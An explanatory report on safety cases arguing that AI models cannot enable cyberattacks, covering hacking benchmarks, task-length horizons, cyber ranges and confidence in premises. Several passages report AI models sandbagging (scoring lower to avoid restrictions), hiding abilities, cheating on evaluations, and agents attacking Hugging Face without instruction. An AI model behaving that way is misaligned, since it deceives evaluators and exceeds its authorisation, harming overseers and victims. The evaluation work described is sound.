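The template partly covers agents. Goemans and colleagues want tests in which an agent works alone, because an attacker with technical skills could build one and get more from it than from a chat window. But they compare the agent's score with a human tier, as if the agent were one more person. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Claude mainly gave the human operators labor, doing most of the work itself, so asking which tier they had reached would miss most of its contribution.

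The template also leaves out agents that attack without anyone's instruction, but those belong under the separate claim about the model's own conduct.

### From practice tasks to a power grid

Once the developer has chosen a scenario and a limit, it needs tasks that stand in for the real attack. The tasks for finding flaws range from locating a known flaw from a short description to discovering complicated new ones that existing tools miss. The tasks for exploiting flaws include attacks on websites and operating systems. The premise is that a model that does badly at these tasks would also be little help to the analyst in attacking a real grid.

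One objection is that a power company may run equipment unlike anything in the tests. Goemans and colleagues suggest having experts judge how closely the tests resemble such equipment, or running experiments to see whether test scores predict success elsewhere. They also mention forecasting tests, in which people predict how a model's results will carry over to untested conditions. If those predictions are usually right, there is more reason to trust later ones.

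The template is ambiguous about whether a model has to fail both sets of tasks. One sentence suggests that failing either is enough, presumably because an attack on a flaw requires both finding and exploiting it. That reading would be unsafe, because an attacker can read about a known flaw and use the model only to exploit it, or use the model to find a flaw and pay someone else to exploit it.

The DeepMind review, which concerned a different harm, gives some idea of how far scores can support a claim like this. For each set of results, the reviewers asked how much more likely those results would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked those abilities in use, which a decision to deploy depends on.

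The developer must explain why its chosen test set-ups cover the ways people would really use the model. In the example, software runs the tasks while a human overseer may give the model hints, and varying the hints shows how little help the model needs to succeed. This set-up suits the analyst in the example, who could also give a model hints, but an analyst working through a chat window or building an agent would need other tests. The low score must also reflect the model's best performance, so Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence of thorough elicitation and an independent review of the results.

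### What nine-tenths certainty adds up to

The template treats every claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues recognise that real developers would have varying confidence in each claim, and suggest attaching probabilities. Doing so has a larger effect than most readers would expect.

Suppose that the argument depends on five premises: that the developer has dealt with novel attacks, that the easiest scenario stands in for the others, that the tiers mark the right limit, that the practice tasks resemble real attacks, and that the set-ups bring out the model's full ability. Suppose also that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is

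0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

A reviewer who checks the premises one at a time would agree with each, and might then accept a conclusion that the argument supports with only 59 per cent confidence. If a premise is false, the model could still be safe, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

The premises are probably not independent. Commercial pressure could lead the same team to pick unsuitable tasks, set a generous limit and stop testing early. If errors tend to occur together, the chance of having none rises, in this example to as much as 90 per cent. It can't fall below 50 per cent, because five doubts of 10 points each remove at most 50 points. Barrett and colleagues call this lower bound the "sum of doubts". It is exact only when no two of the doubts can be true at once, although they describe it as exact when the doubts are independent.

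They applied both calculations to the seven-day promise, using illustrative probabilities of 60 per cent for detection within a day, 90 per cent for revision of the safety case and 80 per cent for withdrawal of the model. Four supporting premises were also less than certain. Multiplying all seven probabilities gave about 20 per cent confidence. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100 per cent gave a negative number, which they treated as zero. Reaching 95 per cent confidence by either method would require a probability of about 99.3 per cent for each of the seven components, and the promise is only a small part of the template. They consider such certainty extremely difficult to achieve.

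Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely the template's eight defeaters are to hold. They had 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, play experts from various fields and revise their answers over several rounds. The estimates for seven of the defeaters were between 62 and 73 per cent. The estimate was 19 per cent for the eighth, which is that a scheming model could hide its abilities even when testers trained it to reveal them.

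These estimates deserve little weight. The method had done well on 100 general forecasting questions, but those are quite unlike doubts about a safety case. The answers hardly changed when the researchers repeated the exercise, which shows only that the model was consistent. If the eight figures were accurate and the defeaters independent, there would be about a 0.03 per cent chance that no defeater holds. But Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of the defeaters before relying on a case, so the figures don't apply to a finished one.

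Because the method multiplies confidence in the premises, each premise a developer writes down lowers the total, and a careless developer who leaves the same premises unstated gets a higher one. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who designed the method, allow manual corrections for this, though these are subjective. They also advise caution about the absolute figures.

The numbers are more useful for deciding what to work on. Barrett and colleagues suggest first investigating the defeaters that are likely to hold, would weaken the argument most and take little effort to check. Adding a second argument can also help more than improving the first. If two fully independent arguments each had a 59 per cent chance of being sound, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one was sound. A safeguards argument could be the second, although a mistake about attackers' capabilities might invalidate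 both.

### Keeping a safety case current

Even a sound argument goes out of date. Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers in established industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. Goemans and colleagues provide for revising the case when the threat changes, but the developer has to know what sort of change should trigger a revision. The reviewers of DeepMind's case wanted it to state what behaviour would make it invalid. They were concerned that developers are trying to make models more capable, and that customers want some of the abilities that would undermine the argument.

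Developers also apply old test results to new models. According to the same review, DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the level of ability it considers critical. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of testing will stay under the critical level. Whether the gap between the two levels is wide enough depends on how fast models improve.

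That speed has been hard to predict. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. If a developer tested every six months, task length would grow by about 70 per cent between tests at the November rate and about 140 per cent at the February rate. A safety margin that looked large enough in the autumn could therefore have been too small by the spring, even before the two later models.

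Outside review is slow by comparison. The DeepMind review took six people about a day a week for three months and covered only one round of comments. The findings would still apply to the model examined, but by then a developer might be about to release its successor.

A developer can prepare a safety case faster by having AI write the documents. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, and that a hurried or machine-written one may not. They propose that the person who approves a deployment should have to explain, challenge and revise the argument, and predict what would happen if something changed. They designed tests of these abilities for two trial scenarios but have not yet tried them on anyone.

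### What has changed since 2024

The template's structure still works, but several things that Goemans and colleagues could reasonably assume in 2024 are no longer true.

The template could treat inability as the usual reason to consider the models of its time safe. AISI found that models completed 9 per cent of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with over ten years of experience. The comparison with the template isn't exact, because AISI uses "apprentice" for people with less than one year of experience. But a developer whose model completes expert tasks will struggle to argue that it could not raise an analyst to the level of someone with one to three years of experience.

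Goemans and colleagues also wrote that earlier language models had not led to novel attacks. Since then, the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* has reported that an attacker developed the first known malware to use "Just-In-Time" AI, which calls on general-purpose AI. Whether this is a novel attack is debatable, since it may be a new way to build familiar malware. Either way, developers can now add this observed technique to their tests of conventional attacks.

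Attacks by AI systems acting on their own were speculative in 2024, but after the Hugging Face intrusion they no longer are. Goemans and colleagues also thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test. Some later models have scored lower when told that a high score would lead to restrictions on them. Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging less relevant to misuse than to a model's own conduct, but it still matters for misuse because a model that hides an ability from testers may still use it for an attacker who asks in a different way or trains it further.

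The inability argument may still be the simplest one available for a small or specialised model. The model's developer would do best to start at the bottom of the template, with scores on current hacking tasks, because there is no point in defending the premises above them if those scores are already too high.

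## Tests on separate hacking tasks

The scores that an inability argument rests on mostly come from tests of one skill at a time. Each test gives the model a single target and a single goal, such as making a program crash or recovering a hidden string. How much one can infer about real attacks from a failure depends on how much help the testers gave the model and what they counted as success.

### Puzzles with a hidden flag

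*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level competitions. The model receives a written goal, any files for the task, and a computer on which it can run commands. Some tasks add a second machine to attack. The model runs a command, reads the output and tries again until it submits an answer or runs out of turns, and it scores only if it submits the right flag.

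Each task's difficulty rating is the time the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, no model working alone solved a task that had taken people more than 11 minutes, but most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues also split tasks into smaller questions to see how far a model got. In one task, GPT-4o could not name the file containing the flaw. The next question happened to mention the file, and the model went on to recover the flag. A model that fails a task without help may need only one hint to solve it.

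The 2024 scores are out of date. On OpenAI's own CTF tasks, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in live contests, and in one of the year's hardest it came 25th, ahead of 93 per cent of the human competitors. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could reliably solve the six longest exercises in AISI's collection, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours.

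A puzzle is easier than a real target in that somebody has made sure it has a solution. A model that can't solve simple puzzles is therefore unlikely to break into well-maintained systems by itself. But a model could fail every puzzle and still be useful for phishing or trying leaked passwords, which the puzzles don't cover.

### Known flaws in real software

*CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects instead of puzzles. In the main task, the model receives a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The attempt succeeds if the program crashes in the expected way. Testers can make the task easier by showing the model the official fix, or harder by having it search for flaws without a description.

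The best score reported by June 2026 was 85.6 per cent, by OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, against 83.8 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Small gaps like this one don't mean much because, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, some published scores cover all 1,507 flaws while others cover a sample of 300.

The skill carries over to previously unknown flaws, called zero-days. The agents accidentally triggered 10 of them while trying to reproduce old flaws. In a later search of 431 projects, GPT-4.1 found 7 confirmed zero-days and GPT-5 found 22. Two models are too few to establish the strong correlation that the CyberGym website reports between benchmark scores and the ability to find new flaws, though the correlation may exist.

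*CVE-Bench* (2025) tests whether a model can exploit 40 flaws rated critical in web applications, which are often directly exposed to the internet. The model gets a running copy of the application and a goal, and in one version of the test it also gets a description of the flaw. A program then checks whether the model has achieved any of eight standard kinds of attack. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists success rates on this benchmark of 7 to 12.5 per cent in March 2025 and 90 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The 90 per cent comes from the benchmark's first version, in which auditors later found design faults, so the exact figure is doubtful. But the rise is so large that the faults probably don't explain all of it.

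A model's failure is most informative when the testers gave it the most help. If a model can't trigger a flaw when it has the source code, a description of the flaw and the fix, it probably can't do so with less. But a real attacker may have something the testers held back, such as a working published exploit, which a model may be able to run even if it couldn't write one.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 flaws to test whether an agent can, in sequence, discover a flaw, prove that it is real and repair it. It therefore covers work done by both attackers and defenders.

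### From a crash to control

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) criticise benchmarks that treat crashing a program as the same as breaking into it, because most of the difficulty comes after the crash. They chose 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and several other browsers that runs the code in web pages. V8 is a hard target with many layers of defence, and they left all of them switched on.

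The model receives a description of the flaw, the official fix, the full source code, and working copies of the program before and after the fix. It doesn't receive an exploit. Its progress is scored on 16 checks, grouped into five levels:

1. It reaches the faulty code.
2. It triggers the flaw.
3. It gains some control inside the sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage.
4. It gains control outside the sandbox.
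5. It runs code of its own choosing.

A program checks whether the exploit works, for example by hiding a new random number in memory and testing whether the exploit can read it. A model therefore can't pass by claiming to have succeeded.

Each model had three attempts of up to 300 turns at each flaw, and its best results counted. In May 2026, the eight publicly available models nearly always reached the faulty code, and each triggered between 5 and 27 of the 41 flaws. None ran its own code under the standard set-up, though GPT-5.5 did so once using OpenAI's own programming software. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code on 18 flaws.

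Four months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen answers in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra took control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set too, and used two zero-days during the test. OpenAI cited both results when it decided how dangerous the model was.

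The five levels clarify what a failure rules out. In May, the developers of most of the public models could have claimed that their models couldn't take over an up-to-date browser through a known flaw. That claim wouldn't extend to a program with no sandbox, where the limited control that several of these models gained might be enough. It also wouldn't cover an attacker who only wants to stop a service, since a crash may do that.

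Models are further from a perfect score on *ExploitGym* (2026), the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. Its 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, scored 48.5 per cent in November 2026. The older GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1 per cent. But in June, Neowin had reported a score of 39.5 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is older still. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the test conditions had probably changed.

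A single model's score can also understate what attackers could do. By July, at least one of OpenAI's models had solved 700 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 78 per cent, and none had solved the other 198. Attackers can try several models and make repeated attempts, so the number of tasks ever solved is often more relevant to a claim of inability.

### Tasks with a price

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, to express models' abilities in dollars. It covers 40 flaws in web applications and has separate pass-or-fail tests for detecting, exploiting and fixing a flaw. Its original results date from May 2025, so they are too old to indicate what current models can do.

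A price makes a score easier to explain to someone outside the field, but it is the amount a company paid for a report of the flaw. That amount depends on the company's budget as well as on how serious the flaw is, and it may be very different from what a victim would lose or a criminal would earn. A model that fails all the tasks with large rewards could still do a lot of damage with flaws that earned small ones.

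Prices are more useful when compared with the cost of an attempt. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw in ExploitBench. Mythos Preview's attempts cost an average of $204 each. With three attempts at each of 41 flaws, the whole test cost roughly $25,000 and produced exploits for 18 flaws, or about $1,400 per exploited flaw. That figure leaves out staff and equipment, and Google pays only the first person to succeed. But the test shows that a model can fail at more than half of its targets and still be cheap to use.

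### How to compute a time horizon

A score of 85 per cent on CyberGym and one of 48 per cent on ExploitGym can't be compared, because the tasks are different. A time horizon puts tasks on a common scale, the time that a skilled person would need for them. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied a method that METR had developed for software engineering. It has four steps:

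1. Measure or estimate how long each task takes a human expert.
2. Run the model on the tasks and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit a curve that relates success to the length of the task.
4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent.

One way of writing such a curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is one hour and k is 1. The model then completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks, 20 per cent of four-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

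So a model can sometimes complete tasks much longer than its horizon. If an attacker gave this invented model a hundred different 16-hour tasks, it would complete about six on average. The horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. For this model, it is one hour at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent.

The doubling time comes from plotting the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, and two points are enough for a rough estimate. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, horizons rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly three hours for the best models of early 2026. That is a factor of about 360, or eight and a half doublings in seven years, which is one every ten months.

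### How fast horizons have grown

AISI estimates the length of tasks, in expert working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. AISI now estimates that this length has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from an earlier estimate of eight. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

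The most recent figures in this series are also the least certain, because only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and few people have been timed on those six. Across the whole collection, AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a similar study of the length of tasks that models can complete with 50 per cent success. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, the study drew on seven existing benchmarks, including Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, and ten professional hackers helped calibrate the times for 291 tasks. The task length doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. The Decoder reports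 that GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours with a larger computing budget.

These growth rates roughly agree with each other and with the doubling time of about five months that Peters found in mid-2025. The horizons differ much more. Peters put the best models of that time at six minutes. Going from six minutes to 3.2 hours takes five doublings, and Opus 4.6 came out only about eight months later, so much of the difference probably comes from the method. Peters notes in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that his first study gave models only one attempt at each task. He also acknowledged in an online discussion that the human times he used might partly explain his low horizons.

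A developer should therefore be careful with a claim such as "our model's horizon is under an hour", because two competent teams could test the same model and get results on either side of an hour. The horizon's growth rate is more reliable, and more useful for deciding how soon to repeat a test.

Models with downloadable weights are a few months behind the best closed models. Lyptus found a gap of 5.7 months for GLM-5. AISI later estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months for two newer open models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability in about half a year.

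### Why easy tasks matter more for inability

Failing an easy task is better evidence of inability than failing a hard one, because a model that fails only at tasks harder than most attacks may still be able to carry out simpler attacks. Goemans and colleagues therefore start from the easiest scenarios.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports on tests it ran with OpenAI on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. It sorted 226 challenges by how hard it expected them to be.

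| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol solved | GPT-6 Astra solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra failed all of the most demanding challenges, as the bottom row shows, but a developer that quoted only this result would provide almost no evidence that the model is safe. During the same tests, Astra found a zero-day in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that ran its own code there. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it had no success against fully hardened ones.

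The table also shows that a model can fail most easy tasks and still succeed at harder ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 86 per cent of the easy challenges but did slightly better on the hard ones, making it even less consistent than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Failure on easy tasks therefore supports a claim of inability only if it is close to total and the tasks are varied.

When a test has few tasks, a model that fails all of them may still be able to succeed on similar ones. Suppose a model fails on all 41 flaws in a test like ExploitBench. If its real success rate on such flaws were 7 per cent, it would still fail on all 41 about one time in twenty. An attacker who used a model with that success rate on a hundred similar flaws could expect about seven exploits.

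For a low score to show that a model is incapable, the model must also have attempted the tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored zero on a test called RemoteExploitBench because it refused every task, even in the version that OpenAI offers to approved defenders, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI made from Astra, completed 95 per cent of the tasks.

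Some errors make models look more capable than they are. A model may remember a published answer or cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. These errors could lead a developer to restrict a weak model. They are less of a problem for a claim of inability, which depends on low scores, because they raise scores.

### When every model passes

A test is saturated when the models tested on it get nearly everything right. A saturated test can't support a claim that any of those models is incapable of a real attack, however carefully the developer connects the test to that attack. It also no longer shows how much the models differ in ability.

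Irregular's collection of short, single-skill tasks has nearly reached this point. On simulated attacks against networks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 per cent and Astra 100 per cent, which makes them look almost equal, but on the harder challenges in the table, Astra solved 86 in total and Sol only 34. Among the short tasks, only those on avoiding detection still left much room for improvement. Both models solved about half of these, which is too many for a developer to argue that either model is incapable of avoiding detection.

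Time horizons have the same problem. Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's longest tasks, so the results can't show at what task length its success rate would begin to fall, and the upper end of its estimated horizon is very uncertain. AISI says that without its cap on computing, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon.

Tests now become obsolete quickly. The best result on ExploitBench rose from 18 of 41 flaws to all 41 in four months, though leaked answers may have contributed. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that Irregular keeps its single-skill tasks private so that models can't memorise the answers, but private tests can still become too easy as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated network that AISI had expected to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest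 cybersecurity test in five hours*.

An old test may still be the right one for a weak model. In May 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, triggered only 5 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench and got no further with any of them. Its developer could learn more from easy puzzles that the strongest models all solve than from a new test that is too hard for any model, because a low score on the easy puzzles would be evidence of inability.

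The strongest models need a harder test than another list of separate tasks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) think that tests should probably include human defenders who can notice and respond to an attack. They expect such tests to be much more complicated and expensive, and the results will depend partly on the defenders' skill.

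## Simulated networks and studies with human users

GPT-5.6 Sol did very well on Irregular's short simulated attacks against networks, but it failed every time AISI asked it to take over a whole hardened network. A developer that used only the short tasks would have overestimated what the model could do alone. Such a developer could also underestimate the risk from a weaker model, because a person might complete the steps that the model can't. To avoid these errors, testers can have the model attempt a complete attack on a cyber range, or run a human uplift study, in which people attempt an attack with and without the model's help.

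### What a range adds to separate tasks

In a single hacking task, the tester has chosen the target and usually knows it has a weakness. On a simulated network, the model may get only a final goal, such as control of a company's main servers. It has to plan which machines to approach and in what order, and link the steps, because a password it finds on one machine may be useful only hours later on another. It also has to notice when a step fails and try something else.

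A model that can recover from errors is much more likely to complete a long attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 95 per cent chance of completing each one. With one try at each step, it finishes the attack about 19 per cent of the time. If it notices every failure and gets a second try that is just as likely to work, this rises to about 92 per cent. Testing the model on separate tasks with one try each would not reveal this difference. On a real network, a second try isn't always possible because the first may have alerted the owner.

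AISI began by adapting public CTFs and later built its own ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that CTFs are simpler and less realistic than real attacks and represent defensive monitoring poorly. AISI's ranges therefore include several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

Some weaknesses also appear only in a running system. The security company XBOW, which tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts, points out that many flaws come from how people configure systems or how individually secure parts interact. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the model did worse without access to the running system than without the source code, even when the flaw was purely in the code.

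People used to be much better than models at multi-step attacks. In April 2025, the training company Hack The Box held a contest in which AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges. They did about as well as the 403 human teams on these one-step problems, but the humans did far better on the final, multi-step challenges, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025).

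GPT-5.6 Sol still had some of this weakness in 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was limited in coordinating an attack and keeping it hidden, and did worse on tasks that required long, consistent reasoning or quick decisions. OpenAI concluded in its safety report that Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. Yet agents running Sol took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the model could harm real companies even though it failed against hardened targets.

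### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from studying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. In April 2026 it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack. Some of them might have succeeded if a human operator had helped the model past one obstacle.

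A later version of Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. If the two versions were equally capable, the later one would still do at least this much better nearly one time in five. If the improvement was real, it may have been small at each step. Assuming all steps are equally difficult, a model needs to complete each about 96 per cent of the time to finish 3 attempts in 10, and about 98 per cent of the time to finish 6 in 10. A small improvement at each step could therefore quickly make a low completion rate out of date.

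The later version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, no model had solved it before, including the earlier version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations.

These results depend partly on how much computing the testers allow. AISI thought that Mythos Preview might do better on The Last Ones with more computing. It charted models' progress on that range up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and newer models got further with the same number of tokens. If a developer stops a run early, the result may reflect that limit rather than the model's ability.

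The ranges in AISI's spring tests had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI planned to test this on harder ranges.

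### Zero Energy

AISI worked with the US security company SpecterOps for five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes a network with separate parts for corporate systems, management and research. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines.

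AISI built a solution into its earlier ranges, as CTF designers do, but it built no route to the goal into Zero Energy. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, citing another outlet, that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route.

The models started on a machine that had access to the network but no passwords for it. Their goal was to gain administrator control of the research section, which they could prove by recovering a stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave them the goal but no further help and no internet access. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

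| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short another run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

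GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it was dependable on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty. But every run was against the same network, so the results are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on a different one.

The cost is low even for an amateur. Goemans and colleagues assume a technical non-expert with a budget of up to $1,000, which would pay for five runs by GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost. The non-expert would still need a version of the model without safeguards, the software to run it, and a way into the target's network.

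According to Help Net Security, the models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. A developer making an inability argument therefore can't assume that a model is limited to the tools or attack routes its testers already know.

### What made the test easier or harder

Some of the differences between Zero Energy and a real attack raised the result, and others lowered it. The conditions below come from accounts of AISI's technical report and blog post. The effects are rough judgements, because AISI did not rerun the test with each condition changed.

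| Condition | Likely effect on the models' chances |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards | Higher than for users of the public versions |
| No people or AI systems responded to the intrusion | Higher than on a well-monitored network |
| Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation | Higher than on a network that uses them |
| The security updates dated from before September 2026 | Higher than on an up-to-date network |
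| A router error gave the models access to internal services | Higher than AISI intended |
| The models only had to recover one administrator's password | Higher than if they also had to steal data or stop a service |
| The network was small and had no cloud services | Unclear |
| There were no real users and no clutter of old systems | Lower, because attackers often exploit both |
| The models had no internet access and no human help | Lower than for an attacker who has both |

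Turning off the safeguards was the right way to test an inability argument, though it would be a serious flaw in evidence for a safeguards argument.

The router error affects the result more directly. AISI had meant the models to break into outward-facing machines first, but the error let them reach protected internal services without doing so. The models therefore started as if they already had a foothold inside the network, which security testers call assumed compromise. Diario TI reports that AISI's review of the range had missed the error.

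The test therefore provides little evidence about whether either Astra model could have broken into the network from outside. It is still relevant to attackers who get in some other way, such as with a leaked password or an employee's help. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of the range will have stronger isolation and test starting positions both outside and inside the network. Comparing the results should show which part of the attack is harder for a model.

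### A floor, and a warning against overreading it

AISI wrote that its findings on what the two models can do "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. Better surrounding software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. AISI also suspects from the models' unfamiliar behaviour that they can do more than it measured.

This is a reasonable claim about the models, but it applies to the network AISI tested, with the router error and the missing protections. The models might have done worse on the network AISI meant to build. The estimate is also not a lower bound on how often they would succeed against real companies with security teams.

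The NCSC addressed that question on the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and said that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

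Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. He based this on the state of security that the NCSC commonly finds, and noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

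The two official statements are compatible because AISI was describing the models' ability and Haigh was describing the danger to organisations. But Haigh's warning doesn't help a developer argue that its model is incapable, because the burden of proof is on the developer. Once a model has taken over one hardened network, the developer can't rely on the lack of proof that it could take over all of them. The developer would need evidence that the missing defences would have stopped the model, which Zero Energy can't provide.

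Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, because AISI has found that they trail the best closed models by four to six months. GPT-6 Astra began rolling out in September 2026, so an open-weight equivalent would arrive in roughly January to March 2027. This assumes that the gap stays the same and that somebody publishes the weights of a suitable model, neither of which is certain.

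### From a simulation to a network with defenders

The main unanswered question is how models would perform if defenders were monitoring the network. Results on Irregular's short tasks give some reason to think that defenders would make a difference. On the tasks that test avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra did hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and both succeeded about half the time. But on the Zero Energy range, Sol never succeeded, while Astra succeeded in every completed run. Astra's success on the range therefore doesn't seem to come from being better at avoiding detection.

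Half is still a worrying success rate, but it does not translate directly into the chance of completing a whole attack undetected, because an intrusion gives defenders many opportunities to notice something. On the other hand, some alarms go off so often that staff ignore them. The models were also not penalized for setting off alarms on The Last Ones, and a model that knew it had to avoid detection might behave differently.

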